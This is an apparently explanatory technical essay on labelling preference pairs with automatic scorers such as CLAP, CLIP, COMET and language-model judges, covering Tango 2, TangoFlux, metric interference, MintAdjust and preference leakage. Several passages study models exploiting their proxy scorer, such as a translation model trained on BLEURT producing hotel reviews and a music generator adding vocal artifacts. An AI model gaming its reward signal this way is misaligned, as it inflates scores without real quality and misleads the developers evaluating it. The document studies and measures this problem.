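Unlike translation metrics, which learn from people's ratings of translations, CLIP and CLAP learn from captions paired with images (CLIP) or recordings (CLAP). Developers use them to score generated images and sound, but their training data doesn't show which of two images or recordings is better. Their blind spots arise because a model needs little information about an image or recording to match it with its caption.

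### How CLAP and CLIP learn to match

CLIP, released in 2021, matches images with text, and CLAP applies the same method to sound. Each has two encoders, one for text and one for images or sound, which turn their inputs into vectors in a shared space. The score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

$$
s(a,t) = \frac{e_a\cdot e_t}{\|e_a\|\,\|e_t\|}
$$

Here $e_a$ is the vector for the audio clip (or image) and $e_t$ the vector for the text. The score is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. *Human-CLAP* (Takano, Okamoto and colleagues, 2025) follows the common convention of counting negative values as 0.

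During training, the encoders receive a batch of $N$ captioned clips and learn to give each clip a higher score with its own caption than with the others. The loss for this is

$$
L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{e^{s(a_i,t_i)/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{s(a_i,t_j)/\tau}},
$$

where $\tau$ is a small positive number that controls how sharply the loss separates close scores. A second term does the same for each caption against all the clips.

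Suppose a batch of 64 includes a clip captioned "a dog barks, then a door slams". The clip scores 0.6 with its own caption and 0.1 with each of the other 63, which describe rain, traffic and so on. With $\tau = 0.07$, the fraction in the formula is 0.95 and the loss on this clip is only 0.05, which the model can achieve just by recognising a dog and a door.

If one of the 63 captions were replaced with "a door slams, then a dog barks" and the encoders ignored order, this caption would also score 0.6. The fraction would drop to 0.49 and the loss would rise to 0.72, so training would push the encoders strongly towards representing order. But a random batch rarely contains such a caption. It also rarely contains both "a dog barks three times" and "a dog barks twice", so training puts little pressure on the encoders to represent counts either.

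### The right sounds in the wrong order

*Audio-Text Models Do Not Yet Leverage Natural Language* (2023) tested how much of a caption these models use by removing all words except nouns and verbs from the training captions. A sentence about a vehicle passing through a forest as birds chirp became "Vehicle passing forest road birds chirp background". The result suggested that the model relied mostly on nouns and verbs, though the test captions may also have been too simple to require more.

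In *CompA*, Ghosh, Seth and colleagues (2023) found support for both explanations. When they shuffled the words in the captions of two standard benchmarks, the share of searches that returned the right item first fell by only 0.04 on average. They therefore built a harder test. In 400 cases, two or three real recordings contain the same two sounds, either in a different order or at the same time. In another 200, the captions swap attributes, such as which source makes which sound. A model passes a case only if it gets every match right.

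| Task | Chance | LAION-CLAP | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order: find the caption for each clip | 19.7% | 24.0% | 90.6% |
| Order: find the clip for each caption | 19.7% | 9.3% | 91.2% |
| Attributes: find the caption for each clip | 25.0% | 34.8% | 80.3% |
| Attributes: find the clip for each caption | 25.0% | 6.5% | 82.4% |

LAION-CLAP is a widely used public version of CLAP. The two tasks of finding the clip for a caption matter most here, because a preference label also compares clips for a fixed caption. LAION-CLAP does worse than chance on both because it can give two captions nearly the same vector. The same clip then gets the higher score for both captions, so the model gets one match right and one wrong and fails the case. A model that guessed separately for each caption would sometimes get both right by luck.

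Suppose a developer asks a sound generator for "a dog barks, then a door slams" and gets two clips. The first has the right order but a faint bark. In the second, the door slams first, and both sounds are clear. A scorer that detects the two sounds but ignores their order will probably choose the second clip. It would also choose that clip for "a door slams, then a dog barks", where it is the correct choice.

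If clarity is unrelated to order, each order wins half the comparisons over many such pairs. By the tilt formula, the model then learns to produce clearer barks but keeps its original mix of right and wrong orders. The scorer could also be biased towards one arrangement. Two sounds are easier to recognise separately than together, so for "a dog barks while a door slams" it could consistently favour clips in which the sounds don't overlap.

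Ghosh and colleagues then trained their own version of CLAP, using captions with the order reversed or the attributes swapped as wrong answers. It found the right clips in 35.6% of the order cases and 22.5% of the attribute cases, with little loss on ordinary searches. This shows that training data is part of the problem, but people still score far higher than 35.6% on the order cases.

Ghosh and colleagues modelled their test on Winoground, which has 400 cases, each with two images and two captions that use the same words in a different order. They report that the image–text models tested on Winoground did no better than chance. A picture of a dog chasing a cat contains the same animals as one of a cat chasing a dog, so a scorer that only checks for the animals cannot distinguish the picture the user wanted from the other one.

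*Don't CLAP* (2026) found similar weaknesses in music. It tested models on choosing between two captions that differed in timbre, in which instrument had the lead role, or in which instrument started first. Given only the captions, Qwen2-Audio, a language model that accepts sound as input, chose correctly 68.2% of the time on timbre and 67.9% on lead role. None of the four contrastive models did as well on either task, even with the music.

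Replacing CLAP with a language model that can listen is therefore not an obvious solution. Adding the music raised Qwen2-Audio's overall accuracy only from 64.4% to 68.1%, and lowered it on timbre. For order and lead role, the music mostly strengthened the choice the model would have made from the text alone. This bias towards plausible captions should partly cancel in a preference pair, since both clips have the same caption. But when *Don't CLAP* gave equal weight to cases where the text-only guess was right and cases where it was wrong, accuracy was between 63% and 65% on all three tasks, so the model made only weak use of the sound itself.

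### Tango 2 and the Audio-Alpaca pairs

In *Tango 2*, Majumder, Hung and colleagues (2024) partly avoided CLAP's insensitivity to order by deliberately constructing bad outputs. They started with Tango, a model that generates sound from text, and used three methods to make preference pairs for a dataset called Audio-Alpaca.

First, they took 14,000 varied captions and had Tango generate four clips for each. The clip with the highest CLAP score became the chosen output, and any of the other three could serve as the rejected one. They did this once with different numbers of generation steps, which supplied 3,004 of the final pairs, and once with the same number, which supplied 2,725.

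Second, they had GPT-4 rewrite each caption so that it was close but wrong. For example, "People cheering and race cars racing by" became "Crowd applauding and bicycles speeding past". Tango's clip from the original caption was the chosen output, and its clip from the altered caption was the rejected one, provided that CLAP scored the chosen clip higher. This gave 4,544 pairs.

The third method did the same for captions that describe a sequence, with instructions to change the order of events. It produced 4,752 pairs. In the last two methods, the label comes mainly from how the clip was made, and CLAP serves as a filter.

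Every pair also had to meet the following conditions under two versions of CLAP.

| Condition | First version | Second version | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum score of the chosen clip | 0.45 | 0.60 | A chosen clip that matches the caption badly |
| Minimum score of the rejected clip | 0.40 | 0.00 | A rejected clip with no relation to the caption |
| Minimum gap between them | 0.05 | 0.08 | Near-ties that the scorer may have ranked by chance |
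| Maximum gap between them | 0.35 | 0.70 | A rejected clip so bad that it teaches little |

Four clips for each of 14,000 captions give 42,000 possible pairs, and the filters kept about 7% of them. Requiring both versions of CLAP to agree removes errors that only one of them makes, but not errors they share, which probably include ignoring order.

The filter may even have removed the pairs most useful for teaching the order of sounds. If two clips differ only in order, their CLAP scores should be close, so the pair would fail the minimum gap. Pairs that also differ in their sounds are more likely to pass. GPT-4's rewrites included many such changes, such as replacing the sewing machine in a caption with a blender, or the man with a woman. In one published example, the supposedly wrong caption says that a sewing machine "is heard after a man's voice", which is the order in the original caption.

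To train on the pairs, Majumder and colleagues used a version of DPO that Wallace and colleagues had developed for image generators. These models learn to remove noise, and calculating the probability of a finished clip is difficult. The loss therefore replaces the log ratio $h(y)$ with the reduction in noise-prediction error relative to the reference model:

$$
h(y)\;\rightarrow\;\|\epsilon-\hat\epsilon_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_n)\|^2-\|\epsilon-\hat\epsilon_{\theta}(y_n)\|^2,
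$$

where $y_n$ is the clip with noise $\epsilon$ added and $\hat\epsilon$ is a model's estimate of that noise. Training raises this quantity for chosen clips relative to rejected ones.

The results were good overall, but they differ depending on the measure.

| Measure | Tango | Tango 2 |
|---|---|---|
| CLAP score | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Difference in detected sounds from the real recording (lower is better) | 1.15 | 1.12 |
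| Fréchet distance from real audio (lower is better) | 2.51 | 2.69 |
| Ordering error rate (lower is better) | 0.882 | 0.870 |
| Listeners' rating of relevance, 1 to 5 | 3.77 | 4.07 |
| Listeners' rating of sound quality, 1 to 5 | 3.81 | 3.99 |

The CLAP score is the weakest evidence because CLAP helped make the labels. The second row comes from a separate program that detects which sounds a clip contains, and the Fréchet distance compares the statistics of many generated clips with those of real clips. The listeners' ratings are the best evidence. At least four people rated each clip, across 50 prompts, and they heard an improvement in both relevance and sound quality. However, the model also received one round of ordinary training on the chosen clips before DPO, so the ratings measure the combined effect of that training and DPO.

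There is little sign that the model learned to follow the order of events. The ordering error rate fell by about one percentage point, and a version trained without the order-altered captions had a rate of 0.88. Listeners' relevance ratings rose by 0.32 for prompts with a sequence of events and by 0.28 for the others. If the model had learned order, that difference should have been larger.

In another comparison, the pairs ranked only by CLAP contributed little. When Majumder and colleagues trained on just those pairs, the CLAP score stayed at 0.54. Training on only the pairs made from altered captions raised it to 0.56. The second set's larger size (9,296 pairs against 5,729) may explain part of the difference, and no human listeners rated either version.

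### TangoFlux and new pairs in every round

*TANGOFLUX* (Hung, Majumder and colleagues, 2024) dropped the altered captions and used CLAP scores for all the labels. In each of five rounds, the current model generated five clips for each of 20,000 prompts. The highest- and lowest-scored clips for each prompt became a preference pair, and the model trained on the new pairs before the next round.

They first checked whether CLAP could select good outputs. The trained model generated *n* clips per prompt, and one version of CLAP picked the best. A different version measured the CLAP score.

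| Clips per prompt | CLAP score | Difference in detected sounds | Fréchet distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.480 | 1.15 | 75.0 |
| 5 | 0.494 | 1.14 | 74.3 |
| 10 | 0.499 | 1.08 | 75.8 |
| 15 | 0.502 | 1.11 | 75.1 |

The rise in the CLAP score is weak evidence of improvement, because one version of CLAP scores clips selected by another. The difference in detected sounds is more informative. It fell from 1.15 to 1.11, though not steadily, and for Tango 2 from 1.11 to 1.06. Selection by CLAP therefore does seem to find clips with more of the right sounds, and the Fréchet distance shows no sign of damage. But the sound detector does not measure whether the sounds come in the right order, and 15 clips is a mild test compared with the hundreds of outputs that caused problems for chat models.

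Hung and colleagues then compared generating new pairs in each round with reusing the first set. With new pairs, the CLAP score rose until the fourth round and the difference in detected sounds kept falling. With reused pairs, the CLAP score peaked by the second round, and by the fifth, both measures were worse than after the first.

They suggest this could be reward overoptimisation. The evidence fits ordinary overfitting at least as well, because the proxy score itself fell. The model was trained repeatedly on the same 20,000 pairs, with the reference model updated each time, so it probably learned features peculiar to those clips.

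Hung and colleagues also corrected the loss because DPO made the model worse at both the chosen and the rejected outputs, as in one of the translation runs. They added a term that trains the model directly on the chosen clip. With this term, the CLAP score was higher and the other two measures were about the same.

After five rounds, the CLAP score rose from 0.431 to 0.480, the difference in detected sounds fell from 1.22 to 1.15, and the Fréchet distance fell from 80.2 to 75.1. The last two improvements suggest that the model learned more than CLAP's quirks. On prompts with several events, however, the CLAP score rose by the same 0.05, while the difference in detected sounds, which another program measured, fell by only 0.03, less than half the 0.07 decrease above.

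With one round of training, CLAP's pairs also did slightly better than pairs from BATON, a dataset in which people marked whether clips fit their captions. The CLAP score was 0.453 with CLAP's pairs and 0.437 with BATON's, and the difference in detected sounds was 1.18 against 1.20. This is weak evidence that CLAP labels better than people do, because CLAP's pairs came from the model being trained and BATON's did not. The gap could be due to where the clips came from rather than who labelled them.

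The human evaluation used 50 difficult prompts with three to six events each. At least four people rated each clip, following instructions to consider whether the sounds appeared in the described order. Hung and colleagues converted the ratings into scores using Elo, a rating system from chess in which a higher score means winning more comparisons.

| Model | CLAP score | Elo, relevance | Elo, sound quality |
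|---|---|---|---|
| TangoFlux | 0.480 | 1,628 | 1,501 |
| Tango 2 | 0.447 | 1,507 | 1,419 |
| AudioLDM 2 | 0.419 | 1,196 | 1,236 |
| Stable Audio Open | 0.291 | 1,268 | 1,444 |

On the usual Elo scale, TangoFlux's lead over Tango 2 in relevance would mean winning about two comparisons in three. Encouragingly, the two models trained on CLAP-filtered pairs came first and second. But the listeners did not hear output from TangoFlux before its preference training, so it is unclear how much of its lead came from CLAP's labels and how much from its newer design.

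The table also shows that the CLAP score is a poor guide to sound quality. Stable Audio Open had by far the lowest CLAP score but the second-highest quality rating. The CLAP scores come from a different set of prompts, but that is unlikely to explain so large a mismatch.

### How well CLAP agrees with listeners

Takano and colleagues measured how well CLAP scores agree with human ratings. About four listeners rated each of 2,405 pairs of clips and captions from 0 to 10 for how well the text described the sound. Spearman's correlation between these ratings and the CLAP score was 0.280 for LAION-CLAP and 0.278 for Microsoft's version. The researchers then trained LAION-CLAP further on 1,925 rated pairs and called the result Human-CLAP.

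| Clips | LAION-CLAP | Human-CLAP |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.280 | 0.457 |
| Real recordings | 0.201 | 0.358 |
| Generated by AudioLDM 2 | 0.332 | 0.538 |
| Generated by Tango | 0.178 | 0.425 |
| Generated by Tango 2 | 0.144 | 0.310 |

Preference pairs usually compare clips from a single generator, so the bottom rows are more relevant than the first. The correlation is lowest for Tango 2, which had already trained on pairs filtered by CLAP. That training may have removed many of the faults that CLAP can detect and left those it can't. But Tango's correlation was already low, and the difference between the two models could be due to chance.

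The normal model from the discussion of translation metrics roughly converts these correlations into label accuracy. With a correlation of 0.144, the highest-scored of five clips would be better than the lowest-scored about 59% of the time. With Human-CLAP's 0.310, this would rise to about 70%. Both estimates assume that the correlation is the same for clips that share a caption as for clips with different captions, which Takano and colleagues did not test. Averages over four listeners are also noisy, so even a perfect scorer would have a correlation below 1.

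CLAP does worse still on speech. Public versions learned from captions that describe voices in little more detail than "a person speaking". In 2023, one team asked listeners how well the output of six speech generators matched descriptions of accent, emotion and setting. The listeners' ratings correlated at 0.028 with the scores of a public CLAP model and at 0.727 with those of a model the team had trained on speech paired with descriptions. The comparison covered only six generators and four test sets, but a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

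*RELATE* (2025), which introduced the dataset that Takano and colleagues used, also supports the case for training on listeners' ratings. It found that a predictor trained on the ratings agreed with listeners better than either public CLAP model did, except on animal sounds and sounds from an ambiguous source.

The XACLE challenge of 2026 made the task a competition, with 7,500 rated pairs for training and another 3,000, rated by different listeners, for the final test. Takano and Yoshida (2026) report in *SPO-CLAPSCORE* that their own entry, which came sixth, reached a correlation of 0.6142, compared with 0.3345 for the organisers' baseline. Their entry still computed a cosine similarity between text and sound, so that formula was not what had limited CLAP's performance.

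Takano and Yoshida put much of their effort into the ratings. One clip received scores of 0, 8, 9 and 10, and the zero pulled its average down to 6.75. They removed listeners who often disagreed with everyone else and rescaled the remaining scores, so that a harsh listener's 6 could count as much as a generous listener's 8.

*The TMU System for the XACLE Challenge* (2026) describes an entry that trained a small language model to predict first CLAP's scores and then listeners' ratings. This is a sensible use for a weak scorer, because the ratings can correct at least some of the errors the model learns from CLAP. However, these results measure agreement on a fixed set of clips, and that agreement may not hold once a generator is trained on the scorer. BLEURT also agreed well with people, but a translation model trained on it began to produce hotel reviews.

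### What the caption leaves open

A caption describes only part of a sound or picture. A scorer can give higher scores to certain choices about the details the caption leaves out, and training will then push the model towards those choices even though every output still fits its caption.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured a case of this in *Improving Text-to-Music Generation with Human Preference Rewards*. Their scorer, TuneJury, uses vectors from CLAP and a music model to predict which of two pieces people would prefer. It was right on 70.3% of held-out comparisons. They scored every clip in the training data and gave the generator the score as an extra input, so that they could later ask for high-scoring music.

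The scores partly reflected whether a piece had vocals, and the generator learned to add vocal-like artifacts to instrumental music. Its Fréchet distance from real instrumental music was 0.515, compared with 0.337 when Kim and colleagues removed the vocals from the training clips before scoring them. Even then, the generator occasionally produced traces of a voice, so they ran each finished clip through a vocal remover three times. They did not use preference pairs at this stage, but pairs labelled by the same scorer would have the same bias.

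They later trained the model on 2,000 pairs ranked by CLAP, following TangoFlux's method. The CLAP score rose from 0.283 to 0.285, which is within the noise. The run was short. An earlier stage had also trained the model on those of its own outputs that had the best combination of CLAP and TuneJury scores, so the CLAP rankings may have added little new information.

Developers can label images in the same way, with CLIP or with a scorer built on it, such as PickScore, which was trained on people's choices between generated pictures. The prompt "a doctor at a desk", for example, leaves open the doctor's age, sex and skin colour, as well as the lighting and style. If a scorer ranks pictures of younger doctors above equally good pictures of older ones 55% of the time, then by the tilt formula, training at β = 0.1 could multiply the ratio of younger to older doctors by as much as 7.4. Every picture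 would still show a doctor at a desk, so a test of how well the pictures match their prompts would not detect the shift.

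## Why the labelling scorer cannot judge the result

Reusing the labelling scorer to evaluate the trained model is convenient but unreliable. The model has learned to produce what that scorer rates highly, including outputs it overrates, so the score will probably rise whether or not quality does. For this reason, the gains in CLAP score after training on CLAP's labels were the weakest evidence that the audio models had improved. A related scorer can mislead in the same way. When He and colleagues trained NLLB on one COMET metric, another COMET metric rose while BLEURT fell by 18 points.

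### Metric interference

Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, call this problem *metric interference*. An evaluation normally computes $\hat q = M(x, h(x), r)$, where $M$ is the metric, $x$ the source, $h(x)$ the system's translation and $r$ the reference. Interference arises when a metric $M'$ has already influenced the translation:

$$
\hat q = M\big(x,\; h(x; M'),\; r\big)
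$$

Here $M'$ is either $M$ itself or a metric with similar errors. Interference is *direct* if the metric picks among finished outputs when the system is in use, as in best-of-*n*. It is *indirect* if the metric shaped the model's weights, by selecting training data or labelling preference pairs. Training a model with DPO on COMET's labels and then evaluating it with COMET is indirect interference.

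The usual remedy is to evaluate with a different metric, which works only if the two metrics' errors are unrelated. To see why, write the two scores as $A = G + E_A$ and $B = G + E_B$, where $G$ is true quality and the errors are independent of it. Suppose that picking outputs by $A$ raises the average $A$ score by $\Delta$. If everything is normally distributed, the average changes in true quality and in $B$ are

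$$
\Delta G = \Delta\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(G)}{\mathrm{Var}(A)}, \qquad
\Delta B = \Delta\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(G)+\mathrm{Cov}(E_A,E_B)}{\mathrm{Var}(A)}.
$$

If the errors are uncorrelated, the covariance is zero and $B$ rises on average by the true gain, however noisy $B$ is. If they are positively correlated, $B$ overstates the gain.

For example, suppose $A$ has a correlation of 0.34 with quality, as xCOMET did in English–German, and is used to pick the best of six outputs. True quality rises by 0.43 standard deviations, while $A$ rises by 3.7 on the same scale. An equally accurate $B$ with unrelated errors would also rise by 0.43. If $B$'s errors instead have a correlation of 0.5 with those of $A$, $B$ rises by 2.1, nearly five times the true gain.

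Translation metrics probably share many errors, since developers train them on similar data with similar architectures. Pombal and colleagues found a correlation of 0.75 between COMET and BLEURT among Chinese translations of the same English sentence. If the two metrics' errors were independent, both would need a correlation of about 0.87 with true quality to agree that closely. Agrawal and colleagues compared metrics with linguists' ratings and found correlations between 0.24 and 0.46. The translations in that study were unusually close in quality, which lowers such correlations, but probably not by enough to explain the difference.

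### Choosing translations with COMET

To measure direct interference, Pombal and colleagues had the translation model Tower-v2-7B translate the WMT 2023 test set. The baseline was greedy decoding, which takes the most probable next word at every step. They then drew 20 candidates per sentence and chose the one that a metric scored as most similar to the others, the method Amrhein and Sennrich used. These are the results for English–Chinese.

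| Metric used for evaluation | Greedy decoding | Chosen by COMET | Chosen by BLEURT |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMET | 87.22 | 88.38 | 87.06 |
| BLEURT | 72.89 | 72.55 | 74.33 |
| CometKiwi | 81.23 | 81.95 | 81.65 |
| xCOMET, with reference | 87.27 | 87.95 | 87.61 |
| chrF | 43.23 | 39.75 | 38.91 |
| BLEU | 44.46 | 40.21 | 39.14 |

COMET and BLEURT scores each rose by more than a point when that metric made the choices, and fell slightly when the other metric did. Pombal and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that people would normally agree with a COMET gain of this size more than 90% of the time, but they warn that this figure is too high for a system that COMET has influenced.

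The fall in BLEURT is fragile evidence. It almost disappeared when COMET chose among 50 candidates or when a 70-billion-parameter version of Tower generated the translations, and in the other three language directions BLEURT rose. chrF and BLEU fell every time. So the consistent disagreement is between learned metrics and metrics that match words or characters.

Most of the divergence between COMET and chrF came from a minority of sentences. When Pombal and colleagues compared the 7-billion- and 70-billion-parameter models, both with greedy decoding, the two metrics moved in the same direction for more than 70% of sentences. When they compared greedy decoding with translations selected using COMET, the metrics moved in the same direction for about 63%, but for about a third COMET rose while chrF fell. Even sentences with no change in chrF gained almost two COMET points on average.

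Human ratings from WMT 2024 show a similar distortion. Pombal and colleagues compared two English–Chinese systems, GPT-4 and Tower-v2-70B, with four others that had not used COMET. People had rated GPT-4 best, while Tower had used COMET to choose its outputs. For the same difference in human score, COMET gave Tower a larger advantage over the four systems than it gave GPT-4. Automatic metrics had ranked Tower first in all 11 of the competition's language pairs, but people had not ranked it first in all of them.

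Language models used as judges have the same problem. When the judge model Prometheus 2 chose the Chinese–English translations, the average grade it gave rose from 3.54 to 4.06, but COMET fell from 81.58 to 80.78 and chrF from 49.80 to 46.99. A second judge, InstructScore, gave a similar result.

### When word matching gives a false alarm

A fall in chrF or BLEU may reflect freer wording rather than worse quality. Tan, Mitani and colleagues (2025) checked this with human evaluation in *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation*. They drew up to 1,024 translations per sentence from Qwen2.5 models of five sizes and kept the one that CometKiwi, a QE metric, scored highest. On average across six well-resourced language pairs, BLEU and chrF++ peaked at 16 to 32 candidates and then fell slightly. Neither metric scored a smaller model's best translations above a larger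 model's.

Four bilingual annotators rated 50 English–Japanese segments per model on a scale from 0 to 100. The 7-billion-parameter model's average rose from 44.66 with one candidate to 67.42 with 1,024, and the 72-billion-parameter model's rose from 69.42 to 74.58. With 1,024 candidates, the 7-billion-parameter model also beat the 14-billion-parameter model with one, which scored 60.22. Direct selection by a learned metric can therefore produce a large, real improvement that word matching does not detect.

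Icelandic gave the opposite result. BLEU and chrF++ fell sharply for every model except the largest, while all the learned metrics rose. Tan and colleagues found that many of the chosen translations switched into unrelated languages such as Chinese. Here the word-matching metrics were right to show a decline, and adding more learned metrics to the evaluation would have made the false improvement look more certain.

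Disagreement between the two kinds of metric is therefore a reason to read the outputs or ask people to rate them, but it cannot show which kind is right.

### Whether training distorts scores less than selection

Pombal and colleagues also tested indirect interference. They fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a small language model, on 80,000 translation examples from a pool of 10 million, selected either at random or by highest score on one of three QE metrics. Each metric produced an almost entirely different selection.

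The training data chosen by CometKiwi produced a better model than random data by all nine metrics in all four language directions. For English–Chinese, COMET rose from 76.78 to 79.28 and chrF from 24.36 to 26.57. The other two selections also improved on random data in that direction by most metrics. Both learned and word-matching metrics showed gains, so the improvement is probably real, but interference still made it hard to tell which of the three selections was best.

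For English–German, however, training on data chosen with xCOMET raised the reference-based xCOMET score from 62.34 to 64.91 but lowered COMET from 69.34 to 65.46 and chrF from 50.75 to 39.61. A developer who looked only at xCOMET would have concluded that the filtering had worked.

Pombal and colleagues suppose that indirect interference distorts evaluation less than direct interference. They left preference training for future work, so this is untested in the setting that matters most for preference labels. Results from Tan and colleagues give some reason to doubt it. For English–Chinese, they compared CometKiwi's choices with a model they trained by reinforcement learning on a larger CometKiwi's scores.

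| Qwen2.5-7B system | BLEU | MetricX | xCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|
| One translation, no selection | 35.2 | −3.10 | 73.62 |
| Best of 1,024 | 35.4 | −2.31 | 79.12 |
| Trained on the metric | 27.8 | −2.43 | 78.01 |

Selection and training produced similar gains on the two learned metrics, but BLEU stayed level with selection and fell by 7.4 points with training. Nobody rated these translations, so the fall could reflect rewording, worse quality or both. DPO on a fixed set of pairs may also cause less distortion than reinforcement learning. Pombal and colleagues cite a closer match, in which Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues found inflated scores after using CPO to train on preferences generated by a metric.

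Inflated scores can accompany real gains. Uhlig, Wuebker and colleagues used a QE metric in place of human preferences for a variant of DPO and confirmed the improvement with human evaluation (*Cross-lingual Human-Preference Alignment for Neural Machine Translation with Direct Quality Optimization*, 2025).

### Correcting the score with MintAdjust

Pombal and colleagues propose a correction called MintAdjust, which needs no human ratings. It replaces the interfering metric's score with the score that other metrics would lead one to expect. To correct COMET scores, a developer would do the following:

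1. Collect translations of the test set from one or more systems that no metric has influenced.
2. Score each translation with COMET and with several other metrics. The main experiment used chrF, CometKiwi, xCOMET and MetricX.
3. Train a regression model to predict the COMET score from the other scores. Pombal and colleagues used a random forest, which averages the predictions of many small decision trees.
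4. Score the affected system's translations with the other metrics, and use the regression model's prediction in place of the real COMET score.

Suppose COMET gives a translation 0.90, but clean translations with similar scores from the other four metrics usually get 0.86. MintAdjust would record 0.86.

Pombal and colleagues tested the method on Tower-v2 with the human ratings from WMT 2024. They used soft pairwise accuracy, which compares how strongly human ratings and metric scores support ranking one system above another. For each pair of systems, a statistical test of whether one is better gives a p-value of $p^h$ on human ratings and $p^m$ on metric scores, and the pair contributes $1-|p^h-p^m|$. A perfect metric scores 1.

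| Metric | All comparisons with Tower | Comparisons with the strongest systems |
|---|---|---|
| COMET | 0.8277 | 0.6775 |
| MetricX | 0.8219 | 0.6522 |
| xCOMET | 0.8199 | 0.6476 |
| chrF | 0.5958 | 0.4556 |
| MintAdjust | 0.8278 | 0.6846 |

MintAdjust came first in both columns, but it beat the COMET scores it was supposed to correct by only 0.0001 and 0.0071. Replacing COMET with another learned metric made the ranking slightly worse, even though COMET was used to choose Tower's outputs, and replacing it with chrF made the ranking much worse.

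A version that used only reference-based metrics and learned from all the other systems did better, at 0.8656, but it was the best of many versions tried on the same test data, so the figure is probably too high. A rescaled average of the same metrics, with no regression model, reached 0.8457, so about half of the gain over COMET didn't require MintAdjust.

MintAdjust can't correct an error that all its inputs share. In the three Japanese–Chinese comparisons between Tower and the strongest systems, the learned metrics scored between 0.21 and 0.22, so they mostly contradicted the human ranking. MintAdjust raised this only to 0.27. chrF scored 0.79 there but only 0.02 for English–Czech, where the learned metrics scored above 0.99, so no single metric would have been a safe choice for both language pairs.

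To use MintAdjust, a developer must also know which metric interfered and have translations from unaffected systems. Such translations are becoming hard to get now that developers use metrics to filter training data, label preferences and choose outputs. Pombal and colleagues tested only direct interference, so it is unknown whether the correction works after preference training.

### ALMA-13B-R

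ALMA-13B-R is a 13-billion-parameter translation model that Xu and colleagues trained in 2024 on preference pairs labelled by automatic metrics. For this purpose they introduced CPO, the variant of DPO that Agrawal and colleagues later favoured. It assumes that the reference model gives every output the same probability, so the reference terms in the DPO loss cancel:

$$
\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CPO}} = -\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}\right) - \lambda\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)
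$$

The second term is the imitation term, and $\lambda$ sets its strength. Dropping the reference model saves memory but removes the constraint that keeps the model close to the original. The imitation term keeps the model close only to translations selected by their metric scores.

Agrawal and colleagues published metric scores and a linguist's ratings for ALMA-13B-R and four other systems. The xCOMET scores shown below are averages across translation from German, Russian and Chinese into English, while the linguist rated 200 Chinese–English sentences.

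| System | xCOMET, into English | Linguist, Chinese–English |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 90.34 | 79.12 |
| Google Translate | 89.83 | 79.85 |
| ALMA-13B-R | 89.43 | 66.02 |
| TowerInstruct-13B | 89.33 | 69.12 |
| TowerInstruct-7B | 88.77 | 68.66 |

xCOMET puts ALMA-13B-R less than a point behind GPT-4, while the linguist put it 13 points behind. The two columns have different scales and cover different languages, so the gaps are not directly comparable. Most of the linguist's gap probably has nothing to do with preference training, since the TowerInstruct models, which had none at that stage, trailed GPT-4 by about 10 points. The linguist also marked up to a quarter of the Chinese source sentences as problematic, and smaller models may handle poor source text badly.

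ALMA-13B-R ranks slightly ahead of both TowerInstruct models on xCOMET but about three points behind them in the linguist's scores. For translation out of English, it had the best MetricX score of all the systems that Agrawal and colleagues compared, ahead of GPT-4, but also the lowest chrF score. Metric interference would produce this pattern, though a preference for freer wording could explain the chrF result. Linguists could test for interference directly by comparing the model's translations from before and after CPO.

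### Preference leakage between language models

A similar problem arises when one language model supplies training data and the same model, or a related one, judges the result. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) define the term as the rise in a trained model's score that comes from the relationship between the two models, not from the quality of its answers. The two models may be identical, one may be trained from the other or on its outputs, or they may belong to the same family, such as two versions of GPT.

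In the main experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each answered 30,000 prompts. Li and colleagues fine-tuned separate copies of two smaller models, Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-14B, on each set of answers. The three large models then judged the trained copies against one another on two standard sets of questions.

Li and colleagues measure the bias by comparing a trained copy's win rate under the judge that supplied its data with its average win rate under two judges. Suppose GPT-4o supplied the data for one copy and Gemini for another. If GPT-4o picks the first copy's answer over the second's in 60% of comparisons and Gemini does so in 40%, each copy wins 60% of the time under the judge that supplied its data. That is a fifth above its average of 50%, so the leakage score is 20%.

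For Mistral-7B trained on GPT-4o's or Gemini's answers, the leakage score was 23.6%. If the two copies were otherwise equal, each would win about 62% of comparisons when its related judge decided them and 38% when the other judge did. The score fell to 8.9% when the judges were other models in the same series, GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and to 2.8% with older models from the same companies. Leakage grew with the share of training data from the related model, and no share was clearly safe.

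The experiment closest to preference labelling used DPO. Li and colleagues first trained Mistral-7B on human-written answers. They then had GPT-4o or Gemini label the better response in each of a set of pairs, and trained a separate copy of the model on each judge's labels. Leakage was only 5.2%, probably because a label shows which response the judge favours but not the judge's own writing style. Showing the model a few example answers without any training gave a score of −2.7%, so 5.2% may be little more than noise.

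However, the leakage score measures disagreement between two judges, so it misses any bias they share. The score for GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 was close to zero for both smaller models. This means either that neither judge was biased towards its own data or that both rewarded the same features. If two judges both favour long answers, a model trained on one judge's labels can learn to pad its answers, get high marks from both and show no leakage. Only people, or another source whose errors differ from the judges' errors, would reveal the problem.

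Style accounts for some of the leakage. When another model rewrote the answers to remove stylistic differences but keep the content, leakage between GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. The judges were little better than chance at recognising answers from models trained on their data. A developer therefore can't detect the relationship by asking a judge whether it recognises an answer, and needs to know where the training data came from.

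### People and metrics at WMT

WMT's yearly competition compares automatic and human rankings of the same systems. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, August 2025) presented the automatic ranking but warned that it might favour systems that used metrics to choose their outputs. The ranking normally combined MetricX, xCOMET, CometKiwi and two language models acting as judges.

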